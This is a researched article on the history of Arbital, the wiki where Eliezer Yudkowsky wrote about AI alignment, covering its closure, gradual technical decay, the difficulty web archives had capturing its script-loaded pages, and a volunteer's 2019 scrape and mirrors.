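# How Arbital's AI alignment pages were preserved and rehosted

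## What Arbital was, what it held and why it closed

Arbital was a wiki for explaining difficult subjects, with an unusually large number of extra features. Alexei Andreev, a programmer, began building it in January 2015 to a design by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky works on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems do what their makers intend, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. He wrote about that problem at length on Arbital. Andreev gave up on the company behind the site at the end of 2017. The text stayed on the site, but nobody was developing it any more.

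Most of what outsiders know about the company comes from *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018), which Andreev posted on 30 January 2018 on LessWrong, the forum on rationality and AI that Yudkowsky had founded in 2009. Andreev warns that his memory is not very good and the dates are fuzzy, but Yudkowsky and the two other members of the team, Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar, reviewed the text before he posted it.

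### Three plans in three years

Yudkowsky proposed the project around the summer of 2014, and Andreev turned it down. He had looked at earlier programs for mapping out knowledge, found that nearly all of them were defunct, and could not see what made this one different. He came back to it in January 2015 because he had no better idea for a company and reasoned that, at worst, he would build a tool useful only to Yudkowsky, which is close to what happened. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code. MIRI's staff got a private test version at the end of 2015, but for many months nobody there except Yudkowsky used it.

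Arbital existed mainly to explain AI safety, but the founders feared that a site on that subject alone, written mostly by one author, would never be widely used or respected. So in 2016, with Rogstad and Zolayvar on board and $300,000 from about nine investors, the team concentrated on intuitive explanations of mathematics. Many people wanted to read such explanations, but hardly anyone wanted to write them. At the peak of this period, about a dozen regulars wrote a few pages every week. Andreev estimates that the site had around 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem.

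Arbital then turned towards discussion. In December 2016, the users alexei and Eric B proposed it in *Arbital as single conversational locus* as a successor to LessWrong, which was then in decline. Their best guess was that LessWrong would at some point become an archive and Arbital its official replacement, and they offered to help move the old content across. Eight years later, Arbital's content was moved to LessWrong instead.

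Early in 2017 Andreev burned out, took a month off and came back wanting to build a blogging platform instead. Rogstad and Zolayvar disagreed and left. Andreev then worked alone on "Arbital 2.0", a separate program with a different database, and the existing site became a lower priority. In *What's up with Arbital?*, his status report from the first half of that year, he wrote that it was "pretty certain" the old platform would not go away, because Yudkowsky was still writing alignment pages on it and relied heavily on its particular features. He added that MIRI would probably adopt it if the venture failed completely. Arbital 2.0 stalled that summer, and by the end of the year he had stopped working on it.

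Andreev and Yudkowsky explain Arbital's failure differently. Andreev thinks almost nobody will do the work of writing explanations or structured debates, however much they like the idea of reading them. Yudkowsky replied in the comments under *Arbital postmortem* that his design had included incentives for writers, that the team ran out of time before building them, and that no version reached the point where he had expected many users to come. Nobody tried the full design, so the evidence does not settle the disagreement. Andreev also reports that Yudkowsky was the only person seriously using the product, and that some features fitted his needs and no one else's. As a result, the site's one prolific author had written his text for software that existed nowhere else.

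### The text at stake

The LessWrong team, who run the forum, took over Arbital's public pages in February 2025. In their announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, they put Yudkowsky's share at "something like a quarter million words", mostly on subjects relevant to alignment. That is two or three books' worth. Four of the pages they recommend most highly give an idea of the matter:

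- *Orthogonality Thesis*: an agent can be as intelligent as you like and still pursue any kind of goal.
- *Nearest unblocked strategy*: if its makers forbid a capable system one harmful plan, it will find the next best plan that they did not think to forbid.
- *Corrigibility*: the property of an AI that lets its developers do something about it when they have given it the wrong values. Agents do not have this property by default.
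- *Mild optimization*: a system with this trait, told to paint one car pink, paints one car pink and stops.

Other people also wrote a good deal. Nate Soares of MIRI contributed a guide to logarithms, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has pages there. Volunteers supplied much of the mathematics. Arbital's *By editor* index lists Mark Chimes as the author of a guide to the axiom of choice, and its *By Likes* index includes Adele Lopez's page on combining vectors alongside Yudkowsky's most popular pieces.

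Few people seem to have known about the alignment pages when the company closed. One commenter on the postmortem searched for links from LessWrong to Arbital and found none outside the forum's little-read wiki, though another user then pointed to a link in one of his own posts. One person who had found the pages rated them above *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI, for giving readers a concrete understanding of AI safety.

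### One page taken apart

An Arbital page, such as *Orthogonality Thesis*, contained more than text and pictures, so it was harder to copy than a plain web page.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* begins with a one-sentence statement of the thesis, then describes an alien who credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. The argument is that we would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips, so a mind that simply wanted paperclips need have no special difficulty either. Yudkowsky puts this more exactly in mathematical notation, asking how many paperclips would result from following a policy π₀. Arbital's authors typed their text in Markdown, a notation for headings, links and emphasis, and their formulas in LaTeX, a code that a program in the reader's browser turns into symbols. A copy that keeps the code but lacks the program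 shows raw LaTeX instead of formulas.

Every Arbital page had an ID and an alias. According to Arbital's help page on the basics, the ID never changes, while the alias is a short readable name, unique on the site, that an author can change. *Orthogonality Thesis*, for example, has the ID 1y and the alias "orthogonality". Either can be used in an address, and *Creating a /learn/ link* (Andreev, 2016) gives "bayes_rule" and "1lz" as two ways of reaching the same lesson. According to Arbital's guide for editors, the program replaced every alias in a text with the matching ID when the author saved the page, and restored the aliases when someone opened it for editing, so that links still worked after an alias changed. The stored text of a page is therefore full of codes like 1y, and anyone who has the text also needs the list of IDs to tell where the links lead.

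Arbital's links also let readers hover over a term to see a summary of the page behind it. According to Arbital's page on Yudkowsky's vision, he wanted to remove a nuisance of ordinary wikis, where a reader who meets an unknown term clicks on it blindly and then has to work out how to understand a whole new page. Authors could write several summaries for one page, placing them between special marks in its text. Arbital's instructions suggest, among others, a very short summary for people who only want the gist and a standard one for most readers. If a page had no such summary, Arbital showed its first paragraph. Links to pages that did not exist yet appeared in red, and authors used them on purpose to tell readers that an idea still lacked its explanation. A copy that drops these red links, or turns them into ordinary broken ones, loses the author's record of what remained to be written.

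A lens was an alternative version of a page, shown as a tab beside the main one. Arbital's guide to lenses recommends them for audiences that need a different treatment, such as an explanation of probability for people who know only arithmetic or a terse formal definition for mathematicians. Someone who disagreed with a page was supposed to vote on it or write a separate page, not add a lens. Each lens was itself a page with its own ID, so copying only what appears at a page's main address can miss whole texts. The permanent link to the help page on basics, for example, contains two codes, 16x for the page and 3j3 for the lens.

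Pages also stood in formal relations to one another. Each could have parents and children, as a textbook has chapters, and looser tags. The relation on which the team spent most effort was the requisite, a page that a reader should know before starting on this one. In the copy on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research, Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, requires one such page, "Paperclip maximizer". A page could also teach a requisite, and readers could mark what they already understood. From these three kinds of record the software worked out a path, a sequence of pages leading a particular reader to a particular subject. Arbital's description of the procedure runs roughly like this:

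1. List the requisites that the reader wants to learn.
2. Strike out the ones the reader already knows.
3. For each that remains, find a page that teaches it. A scoring function chooses between candidates and, other things being equal, prefers the page with fewer requirements.
4. Take the requirements of those pages and go back to step 2.
5. Flatten the resulting tree into a single sequence in which every requisite comes before the pages that need it. If two pages require each other, break the circle arbitrarily.

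The program assembled a path of this kind on request, so the path is not a document. Anyone who saves the pages one by one loses the path, unless they also save the relations between pages and write software that can read them. The rest of the site has the same problem to a lesser degree. Arbital's longer introduction stresses that the shared software produced everything on the screen from the authors' Markdown and the network of requisites, and that no page had its own code.

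*Arbital features* (Andreev, 2015) describes two kinds of vote that readers could cast on a claim, which is a page whose title states a proposition. For a factual claim, such as "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer", users estimated a probability. For a claim about what ought to happen, they marked how far they agreed. Anyone could see the distribution of votes and who had cast them. Readers could also like a page to show that they thought it did its job well, whether or not they accepted its conclusion. Likes were also public, and they moved a page up in search results and earned its author karma, the site's measure of reputation. A copy of a claim without its votes therefore loses the record of what named people thought of the proposition.

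Users could comment on a whole page or a selected passage, and each comment was itself a page with its own ID. In January 2016 a reader, Geraschenko (2016), objected to the Orthogonality Thesis in comment 1m1. He wrote that people can treat the thesis as true but useless when defending it and as useful but implausible when drawing conclusions from it, and may not notice that they have switched. Yudkowsky replied. The exchange is a serious discussion of what a critic might see as the page's central weakness, but it has a different address from the page.

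Arbital's server also kept the old versions of each page, and editors could compare them or restore one. The Alignment Forum's revision history for *Orthogonality Thesis* has 33 entries, including several from the first days of July 2017, when Andreev was already working on the other program. Yudkowsky made further changes in February and December 2018, after the postmortem, so copies taken a year apart may differ in wording.

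### What was to become of it

In January 2018 Andreev was shutting the company down. He wrote that all the software and intellectual property would go to MIRI. Several people, including one of the investors, had asked for the program to become open source, so that anyone could read, run and change the code. He thought this would probably happen.

Arbital's software had a server written in Go, an interface built with Angular 1 (Google's framework for web applications) and a MySQL database for the content. Andreev was already glad to have chosen different tools for Arbital 2.0. A commenter who wanted to run a private copy of the site promised to contribute documentation and scripts as soon as the code was released under a normal open licence. No announcement of such a release has been found, though there may have been one.

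The code mattered because rebuilding the site without it would be a big job. Andreev estimated that a description of what the team had built, exact enough for a stranger to reproduce it, would take about 200 pages, and that the team had finished perhaps 15% of what Yudkowsky had in mind. Andreev did not treat the content as a worry. Arbital's index of help pages lists an "Arbital archive", described as "An archive of all public content on Arbital!", which suggests that the team had made a bulk copy or meant to. But the postmortem gives no location for such a copy, and Andreev named nobody who would keep the server running after the company closed.

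## The original site after 2017

Arbital stayed online for about seven years after Andreev gave up on the company. When the LessWrong team announced in February 2025 that they had copied its public pages, the old site was still up, but pages could load slowly or not at all. The site had deteriorated one function at a time, apparently without anyone switching anything off on purpose. Most of the evidence for this is complaints users posted on LessWrong.

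### Who kept it running

By its last years at the latest, Arbital ran on Google App Engine, a managed platform. The customer uploads a program, and Google supplies the machines, replaces the ones that fail and restarts the program if it crashes. A finished site of this kind can stay up for years with little maintenance. Someone has to renew the domain name and pay for the server and database, but a programmer is needed only when something breaks.

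No public source establishes who paid for the hosting or who held the account with Google. MIRI is the obvious candidate because it was to receive the software. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* says that the LessWrong team worked with MIRI on the move and would redirect the old addresses only after Yudkowsky signed off. This suggests that MIRI and Yudkowsky still had a say over the site in 2025, but someone else could have paid for the hosting.

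In 2018, Patrick Stevens, who had written a lot of material for Arbital, asked for a dump of the site's data and was told that this was too difficult. He mentioned the request about a year later in a comment on *Arbital Scrape V2*, a post by the LessWrong user emmab, who had downloaded the site without access to the server and was offering the copy to others. Stevens wrote only that he had asked "them", which could mean Andreev, MIRI or someone else with server access.

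There are also signs of occasional repairs. Oliver Habryka, a member of the LessWrong team, later described Arbital as going through "another round" of decay, which implies an earlier round and presumably a repair in between. He also knew why the latest fault was hard to fix, which suggests that he had looked at the system himself or talked to someone who had. He may already have known the code, since a commenter under *Arbital postmortem* who appears from the replies to be Habryka mentions having joined Arbital after Andreev went on his break in 2017.

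The writer Gwern reproduces Habryka's remark on his own website, where the word "Arbital" links to a LessWrong address. This might mean that the LessWrong team were running the old site by then, but the clue is too weak to use because Gwern or his software could have changed the link afterwards.

### Slow pages

The worst fault for readers was that pages loaded slowly or not at all. This problem began before the closure. In *What's up with Arbital?*, Andreev called the site "mostly stable, though a little slow sometimes", and a commenter felt guilty about having sent people to servers that were already overloaded. Andreev wrote in his postmortem that the team had to keep optimising the program so that everything loaded reasonably fast. After he stopped, it seems nobody did this regularly.

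Complaints about the site's speed then grew stronger. Early in 2018, a commenter who recommended the index of alignment pages warned that it loaded slowly. By the middle of 2019, emmab found the whole site "unusably slow" and gave this as a reason for copying it. In *arbital scrape v2*, a follow-up post with a corrected copy, emmab asked people not to download the pages from arbital.com again without good reason, and disabled the part of the copying program that did so. The post does not explain the request, but emmab had just downloaded the entire site and probably had a fair idea of how much traffic it could handle.

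Arbital's loading problems also came up on the discussion page for LessWrong's article on the orthogonality thesis. In May 2016 a user called Rmoehn wrote that the article was too thin for a newcomer to understand, and suggested sending readers to the Arbital page instead of repairing it. Another user later replied that the Arbital page was apparently dead. A third said it was still there, but that Arbital's pages sometimes failed to load, or took 15 seconds or more. Neither reply has a clear date. By February 2025 the LessWrong team were similarly describing the site as slow "when it loaded at all".

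The way Arbital delivered its pages is probably part of the explanation. On a simple website, the server sends a finished document, and the reader can start on the first paragraph while the rest arrives. Arbital's pages depended on a program in the reader's browser, which had to load, request the page's contents from the server and then lay them out. If the server was slow to respond, the reader could be left with a frame and no text. emmab's copying program worked from the raw page contents and had to generate ordinary web pages from them.

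The long and irregular waits may have a second cause. To save money, managed platforms often stop a program when it has no visitors and restart it when someone arrives. That person has to wait for the restart, while someone who comes a minute later gets the page at once. This would happen often on a site with few readers, and would explain why one person saw a dead page and another a working one. Nobody who ran Arbital seems to have said whether this was the reason.

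### Broken search

In 2019, emmab complained that the site was slow and hard to search. By the time of Habryka's comment, the search function was completely broken.

The lack of search mattered more on Arbital than it would on a blog, where a visitor can scroll back through the posts by date. Arbital's text was spread over many short pages, many of which a reader would want only after meeting an unfamiliar term. Without search, the reader had to know the address already, follow links from another page or go through one of the long indexes, which were among the slowest pages on the site. When someone asked Andreev in 2017 how to see which mathematics pages existed, he gave them the index for the subject and warned that it would take a long time to load. Finding pages was therefore harder for newcomers who did not yet know what Yudkowsky had written than for regular readers with a few bookmarks.

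### No accounts and no login

By the time of the import, new users could not register and existing users could not log in. The LessWrong team say only that visitors might have noticed this during "the last few years", so it is unclear when registration and login stopped working, or whether they stopped at the same time.

This made little difference to people who only wanted to read articles, but anyone without a working account could not correct a mistake, reply to an objection, or record a probability on a claim. Stevens and the other volunteers who had written the mathematics pages would have been unable to edit them unless they were still logged in.

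Outsiders found it hard to take part in Arbital even while the site still had a developer, and later faults shut them out completely. In the comments under *What's up with Arbital?*, one user reported being unable to create an account and asked whether the site required someone's approval or was broken. Andreev replied that registration was working then. Another user could find no comment box under a discussion, only a button for proposing one. Andreev explained that the team had worried about trolls, "somewhat prematurely", and so had required each blog's owner to approve what others wrote. He said he could add a setting for open comments if enough people wanted it, but that new features for the old site were not a high priority.

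### Why repairs were hard

Habryka's comment is the only public statement that gives a technical reason for the decay. It survives in *Proposal*, Gwern's essay about combining forums with wikis, which quotes it in full. Habryka was wondering how LessWrong could encourage users to write pages and keep them up to date, as Gwern does on his own site. He mentioned that Arbital was "slowly rotting away" and that its search was broken, which was very hard to fix because of "annoying" restrictions on Google's platform. The essay doesn't date the comment, but Habryka was still only thinking about moving Arbital's content to LessWrong, so he must have written it before February 2025, most likely in 2024.

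He did not say which restrictions he meant, but in general a managed platform can keep an old program running while making it hard to repair. The provider decides which versions of the program's dependencies to support. It may let an existing program run for years after it has stopped accepting new programs of the same kind, so problems appear only when somebody tries to change something. Someone who runs an old program on their own machine can keep the old version of everything it depends on, if they accept the security risk.

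Correcting even one line of the search function would mean rewriting part of the program. The programmer would have to upload the whole program again, and the platform now requires a newer version of the programming language. Some of the libraries the program uses (ready-made code by other people) don't work with that version, so the programmer would have to replace them too. The provider may also have replaced one of its built-in services, such as file storage or search, with a product that takes different commands. A mistake in the new version could take down pages that were still working, which is a good reason to leave the program alone.

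Arbital was a poor candidate for such a rewrite. Andreev was already calling its technology "somewhat obsolete" in 2017, and said that the code had accumulated many unnecessary features. He also regretted building the interface with Google's Material components, a set of ready-made buttons and menus, because they had turned out to be too heavy. Anyone who took on the repair would have had to learn a large and unusual program that its own developer had wanted to replace. The work would have fixed the search, but the site would still have had very few writers.

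Habryka was already considering importing all of Arbital's content into LessWrong, which the LessWrong team eventually did "rather than try to keep it afloat". Judging by his comment, this was a sensible choice, because LessWrong already had a working wiki and paid maintainers who were likely to fix any faults.

### Was the site read-only?

Arbital was read-only for almost everyone by the end of this period, but the revision history of the orthogonality page shows that some people could still edit it for at least part of that time.

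Besides Yudkowsky's two changes in 2018, the edit history that LessWrong took over from Arbital lists one by Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, on 8 June 2022, and another by Yudkowsky on 19 November 2023, almost six years after the company closed. The 2023 edit is the better evidence that work on the argument continued. It added 28 characters and removed 17, which exactly matches a correction to one sentence about the strong form of the thesis. The sentence had said that there is no extra difficulty in "creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal", beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. Yudkowsky changed the quoted words to "the existence of an intelligent agent that pursues a goal". A reader could take the older wording as a claim about how hard engineers would find the job, whereas the newer wording is only about which minds are possible.

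He presumably made this change on the old site, since the sentence belongs to Arbital's text and the import was still more than a year away. Bensinger's entry is harder to interpret. It shows no characters added or removed, so he may have changed only a setting. LessWrong also had its own page on the subject before the import, and an entry with no visible change could conceivably have come from there.

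The public evidence does not show how Yudkowsky got in. The login may still have worked in November 2023 and broken later. He may have been using a browser that had stayed logged in, since a site can go on accepting an old session after its login form has stopped working. Or someone with access to the database may have helped. Arbital became read-only to the public at some unknown date, but at least one insider could still edit it until late 2023. Copies from 2019 therefore have the older sentence, and anyone who assumes that the text stopped changing when the company closed will miss the correction.

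### Failing is different from disappearing

When a page has been deleted, the server normally returns a "not found" error at once, so the reader knows to look for a copy elsewhere. Arbital's readers often got no such error. For the first ten or fifteen seconds, a program that was still starting up, a failed request and a wrong address could all look the same. Waiting was the right response in the first case and reloading the page was better in the second, but neither would help if the address was wrong.

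People therefore gave honest but opposite accounts of the same site. Someone who followed a link and saw nothing could not tell that other readers were getting through. The user who thought the orthogonality page was dead had probably given up before it loaded, or had met one of the failures that the other user described. Meanwhile, a parent commenting under *Arbital postmortem* objected to the idea that Arbital was dead, because its guide to Bayes' rule had just taught them and their daughter something they had given up on understanding.

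A page that returned an error on the original site could still survive in a copy. In 2019 a commenter on emmab's first copy noticed that it lacked Yudkowsky's dialogue on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. The commenter also got an error at the original address, which seemed to be good evidence that the dialogue was gone, but by 28 June had found it in emmab's second copy.

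## Copies in general web archives

Readers who could not load an Arbital page could look for a copy in a web archive, a service that keeps dated copies, or snapshots, of web pages. The best known is the Wayback Machine, which the Internet Archive, an American non-profit, launched in 2001. Arbital's pages were harder to copy than plain pages of text, which web archives usually handle well, because the reader's browser had to assemble them. Nobody seems to have published how many of the snapshots are readable.

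### How a web archive makes and replays a snapshot

The standard method, as Weigle, Nelson and colleagues describe it in *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023), goes roughly like this:

1. A program called a crawler requests an address and stores the server's response. For a web page this is normally a file of HTML, the code that holds the text and its layout.
2. The crawler searches the HTML for more addresses. Some lead to other pages, and some to the images, style sheets and scripts that this page needs.
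3. It adds these addresses to a queue and works through them. Most crawlers fetch everything one link away from the starting page before they go any further, so a script may enter the archive long before or after the page that uses it.
4. The archive files each response under its address and the time of capture. It keeps the older versions when a new one arrives.

A reader requests a snapshot by the page's address and a date, and the archive's URL for the snapshot contains both. *Understanding Web Archiving Services and Their (Mis)Use on Social Media* (2018) gives the example of Google's home page on 5 February 2010. Its Wayback Machine URL includes the digits 20100205062719, which give the date and time to the second, followed by Google's address.

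The archive then sends the stored HTML, with the links rewritten to lead to other snapshots instead of the live web. Each rewritten link includes the date and time of the snapshot it appears in. The archive rarely has a copy from exactly that second, so it sends the nearest one, earlier or later. The page may therefore combine pieces from different days, which is a problem if one of those pieces is the text but not if it is an unchanged logo.

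### Why pages like Arbital's are hard to capture

On a simple site, a crawler gets the text when it fetches the page. On Arbital, the text came only when a program in the reader's browser made a second request for it. Heritrix, the Internet Archive's standard crawler, does not run such programs, so it could save a page's frame but not its text. It may also fail to discover other pages, because the links to them arrived with the text.

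Replay creates another problem, because the stored program runs in the reader's browser and requests data that the archive may not have. Researchers had documented this by the time Arbital was getting started. *Archiving Deferred Representations Using a Two-Tiered Crawling Approach* (2015) describes a page that used JavaScript to load three further items. Heritrix missed all three, while PhantomJS, a browser that runs without a window, found two. When someone opened the Heritrix copy, the page's scripts still ran and either got a "not found" error or fetched the current version from the live web. The second outcome is more misleading, because a snapshot that loads its text from the original server looks complete until that server goes offline.

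According to *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (2022), some archived pages repeatedly request items that the archive doesn't have, and enough of these requests could overwhelm it.

A crawler can also miss the most important thing on a page without leaving a visible gap. In January 2012 Wikipedia covered its articles with a protest notice against SOPA, a US bill on online piracy. *Adapting the Hypercube Model to Archive Deferred Representations and Their Descendants* (2016) reports that the crawler Heritrix copied Wikipedia during the protest but missed the notice, because JavaScript loaded it.

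Weigle and colleagues measured a related fault on CNN's front page. From 24 April 2015, the page loaded most of its stories through separate requests, so the Wayback Machine often combined the page from one day with stories from another. In almost 15,000 snapshots made between then and 21 July 2016, the page and the content below its main story were captured more than two days apart, with a maximum gap of 90 days. In a sample of 600 snapshots taken over ten months in roughly the same period, 45 showed the same lead headline, although CNN had changed its front page many times. The mistake was hard to spot because the page did not display its date prominently.

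Those snapshots date from the years when Yudkowsky was writing much of his Arbital text, but an encyclopedia article changes far less often than a news page, so a mismatch of a few weeks would usually matter little. It could still mislead someone who wanted the exact wording. If the archive had combined the 2024 frame of *Orthogonality Thesis* with data from 2017, the reader would see a 2024 date but the old version of the sentence that Yudkowsky corrected in November 2023.

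The solution is a crawler that opens each page in a real browser, lets the scripts run and saves everything they request, but this is much slower. As of 2023, the Internet Archive used this method when someone submitted a single page through its "Save Page Now" form, but still made most of its other copies with Heritrix. A separate service, archive.today (also known as archive.is), always uses a browser. According to Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, it stores each page as a static copy of up to 50 megabytes, along with a screenshot. A static copy doesn't request its text again on replay. But archive.today only saves pages that someone submits, and Arbital's text was spread over a great many short pages.

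### What is known about Arbital's snapshots

There appears to be no public count of the Arbital pages in the Wayback Machine or archive.today, and no published test of whether they display. The general studies cannot establish either, because a reader may have saved a particular page through a browser-based form, and some sites send crawlers a version of each page with the text already in it. It is unclear whether Arbital did so.

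Citations are little help in finding archived copies. One Wikipedia reference on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue similar sub-goals, links to a Wayback snapshot from April 2023. Yudkowsky wrote about this subject on Arbital, but the snapshot shows LessWrong's own page on it, almost two years before the Arbital import.

A count of successful captures could be badly misleading because it might include empty pages. The Internet Archive lets programs request the snapshot nearest to a given date, and its reply includes the status code that the original server sent. A code of 200 means that the server answered normally, but Arbital's server could have sent that code with a frame that contained no text. Someone would have to open the snapshots in a browser to find out how many are usable.

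In his guide *Archiving URLs*, the writer Gwern Branwen advises people who repair broken links to choose the earliest snapshot, because later ones tend to suffer from redesigns, spam and missing parts. Early snapshots of Arbital are also more likely to work because when the site's pages were slow or failed to load in its last years, a crawler that gives up after a fixed wait would have saved nothing or an error. But the earliest snapshot of a page that Yudkowsky kept revising lacks his later corrections, so a reader may have to choose between a copy that probably works and one that has them.

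Branwen also points out that an archive may hold a page under one address but not under another that leads to the same page. An Arbital page with no snapshot under its alias, such as "orthogonality", may therefore still be archived under its ID, in this case "1y".

### Private copies

People who cite many web pages sometimes keep their own copies. Branwen is the best-documented example among Arbital's readers. He wrote a program that downloaded the pages he visited and cited and submitted them to public archives, but he regularly found that a link had died and the archives had no copy. He cites a 2012 finding that archives had saved fewer than 35% of common web pages, typically once.

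In February 2020 Branwen began relying mainly on local copies to protect the links on his site. A tool called SingleFile opens the page in the Chrome browser, loads what the scripts request and saves the result as one static file. Branwen then opens the file to check that it is readable. If it isn't, he makes another, sometimes after scrolling through the page to force its pictures to load or deleting menus that cover the text. By March 2023 the collection covered 14,352 links and took up 47 gigabytes.

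Checking by eye makes these copies more trustworthy than an unexamined snapshot of the same page, since it would catch an Arbital frame with no text. The method doesn't scale well, though, because Branwen copies the particular pages he links to. Anyone following it would get the whole of Arbital only if they had cited all of it.

Branwen's site holds a copy of Andreev's postmortem, but Andreev published that on LessWrong, so it does not show whether Branwen copied any of Arbital's own pages. His copies are also hard for outsiders to find. He asks search engines not to index them, partly because some publishers might object, and he does not want to maintain them indefinitely.

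Branwen's software relies at least sometimes on someone else's copy of Arbital. *LinkArchive.hs*, an unsigned guide to his archiving code, explains how his site shows a linked page in a small window so that readers can stay on the article. For links to Arbital, the code replaces the original address with the matching one on GreaterWrong, an independent site that shows LessWrong and Arbital in a faster, simpler form. If GreaterWrong went offline, those windows would stop working even if Branwen's own server was still running.

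### What a working snapshot lacks

Web archives look up pages by address, so a reader who wants to find everything Yudkowsky wrote about paperclips, for example, cannot search the text of all the Arbital snapshots for the word. The reader has to follow links from a known page or an index, as on the live site after its search broke, and any link in an archive may lead to a page that the crawler never saved.

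A snapshot cannot generate a new path for a reader. Summaries and lenses may also be missing. If Arbital loaded a summary only when a reader hovered over a link, a crawler that never hovered would probably not have saved it. An archive.today copy would presumably have the text of whichever lens was open at the time, but the tabs for the others would not open them.

Archives can also go offline. In October 2024 attackers stole data from the Internet Archive and flooded its servers with traffic, and it shut down its services for several days. The Wayback Machine came back first in read-only form, so people could open old snapshots but not save new ones. Arbital was still unreliable then, and a reader who followed an Arbital link during the outage could easily have found that neither the page nor its snapshot would load. The outage did not affect archive.today, but there is no obvious reason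 to expect that site to be more durable. Archive Team quotes a January 2017 statement that donations to archive.today brought in little more than $1.50 a day.

### Can archives copy the new LessWrong pages?

Arbital's text is now also on LessWrong. LessWrong's pages depend on JavaScript too, but its server sends the text of a post in its first response, so a crawler can capture it without running any scripts. In 2020 a user complained that a LessWrong post did not display correctly in the Wayback Machine. One of the forum's developers explained that the archived copy ran LessWrong's program, which then sent requests to servers that did not exist. The archive contained the text, but the program interfered with displaying it. The Effective Altruism Forum, which runs on a version of the same software, had the same fault.

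It is unclear whether the LessWrong team have since fixed this. A private archiving service captured the LessWrong post *Is Bayesianism Susceptible to the Mail-Order Prophet Scam?* on 1 April 2026 and labelled the capture complete, but its plain text is only 1.9 kilobytes and begins with a reader's comment instead of the post. The label may mean only that the program finished running.

A search index, which like a web archive collects text with a crawler, provides some evidence of how well crawlers can capture the pages that came from Arbital. The index has the main text of *Finishing your Bayesian path on Arbital*, by Yudkowsky, So8res and alexei, from the Alignment Forum's copy of the wiki, including the line naming the two pages that a reader should know first. It has less of the revision histories. For *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, it has the title of the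 history page and a notice that the site requires JavaScript, but none of the edits. Its copy of the history of *Proof of Bayes' rule* has no edits either. That copy includes an appeal for LessWrong's 2026 fundraiser, so the problem persisted well after the import.

The Wayback Machine may preserve more than this index, particularly when someone submits a page by hand. But a crawler with the same limits would save an imported article without the record of who changed it and when. For *Orthogonality Thesis*, the missing record would include the evidence that Yudkowsky was still correcting the page in 2023.

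The developer who explained the fault in 2020 suggested that, until he could fix it, people archive GreaterWrong's version of a post instead. That advice still makes sense for anyone saving an imported Arbital page, provided they open the snapshot afterwards to check that the text is there.

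## The volunteer scrape and the independent mirrors

Web archives saved Arbital one page at a time, and which pages they saved depended largely on luck. In June 2019 a LessWrong user called emmab tried to copy the whole site at once because, as emmab wrote in *Arbital Scrape*, it was "unusably slow and hard to search". Two public mirrors appeared the same month. One used emmab's files, and the other probably did too.

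### Two versions in three weeks

The first version is dated 6 June 2019 in GreaterWrong's archive of LessWrong posts. It came as a downloadable file and as web pages hosted on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. emmab offered to tidy up and release the copying program if anyone was interested. Another user replied that they were working on something similar, so emmab decided to wait and see whether theirs was better.

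Patrick Stevens, whose request for a data dump had been refused about a year earlier, was one of the first to thank emmab. He introduced himself as the person whose name was all over the screenshot. Arbital's indexes credit him with many pages, including those on Rice's theorem, Bézout's theorem and factorials. He had not bothered to scrape the site himself after the refusal, so he got the copy of his own writing from emmab, a stranger.

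A database dump would have been better than a scrape because it could have included everything in the database, such as old versions of pages and the votes on claims, whereas a scraper gets only what the server sends to an outside visitor. Stevens did not pass on any explanation of why a dump was "Too Difficult". Exporting a MySQL database is normally routine, but Arbital's presumably also contained private material, such as email addresses and unpublished drafts, that someone would have had to separate from the public text. That may have been the difficulty, or the people with access may not have had time.

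emmab's first version had gaps. The best-documented one is Yudkowsky's dialogue on Solomonoff induction. Its original address suggests why it was missing. The address consisted of the alias of the main page on Solomonoff induction, followed by "l=1hh", where the "l" presumably stands for "lens". If emmab's program had collected only the main pages, it would have missed alternative versions like this one. The dialogue is a long piece of original writing, not a minor variant of the main page.

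GreaterWrong's list for the end of the month shows the second version under 25 June. This version included the dialogue and other missing pages. emmab had also improved the formatting of links and formulas, and had linked the pages to one another so that readers could move between them without leaving the copy. This time the download also contained the program and a record of its changes.

### How emmab made the copy

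emmab did not publish a full description of the method, but the two posts and the comments under them give the outline:

1. The program asked Arbital's server for the contents of each page. The server replied in JSON, a plain-text format that stores information under named headings.
2. It saved these replies to disk as they were.
3. It then worked through the saved replies and produced an ordinary HTML file for each page, with links to the other files.
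4. A reader could download the whole collection and open it in a browser. Only the formulas and a few interactive demonstrations still needed a program to run. MathJax, a widely used piece of software, turned the LaTeX code into symbols.

Arbital's design had caused trouble for web archives because the text loaded separately from the page frame. This separation helped emmab, whose program could skip the frame and save the text as the server sent it.

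Keeping the JSON also let emmab correct mistakes without going back to Arbital. Suppose the program mishandles a backslash and garbles the formulas on 500 pages. Someone who has saved only the finished HTML may have to download all 500 pages again or try to reconstruct the originals from the damaged versions. emmab could fix the program and rerun step 3, which would put no load on the old server. Most of the improvements in the second version were of this kind. The missing pages were probably the exception, because they would have to be downloaded first.

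According to emmab, the program in the second version would "simply regenerate the HTML" from the saved data. At first, emmab released the code only in the zip file, not on GitHub, to discourage other people from downloading Arbital again. Some readers downvoted this explanation, and emmab offered to reconsider.

Anyone who wanted to present Arbital in a different design could start from the JSON and ignore emmab's pages. Neither the JSON nor the pages could contain anything that Yudkowsky wrote or corrected after June 2019, unless somebody ran the download again.

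### One licence for the code, another for the text

Anyone who wants to republish the collection needs permission for both the program and the articles. A commenter asked emmab to add a licence for the program, and emmab chose two. The MIT licence lets people use, change and pass on a program as long as they keep the copyright notice, and the Unlicense gives up the author's rights altogether. Both licences cover only emmab's own work, so they do not apply to Yudkowsky's essays or Stevens's proofs.

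Arbital evidently had its own licence. emmab eventually put the code on GitHub "now that I know arbital's license", but did not name the licence, and no other public statement of its terms has been found. The remark more likely refers to Arbital's text than to its software, because the GitHub collection contained Arbital's articles and there is no sign that emmab had Arbital's own program.

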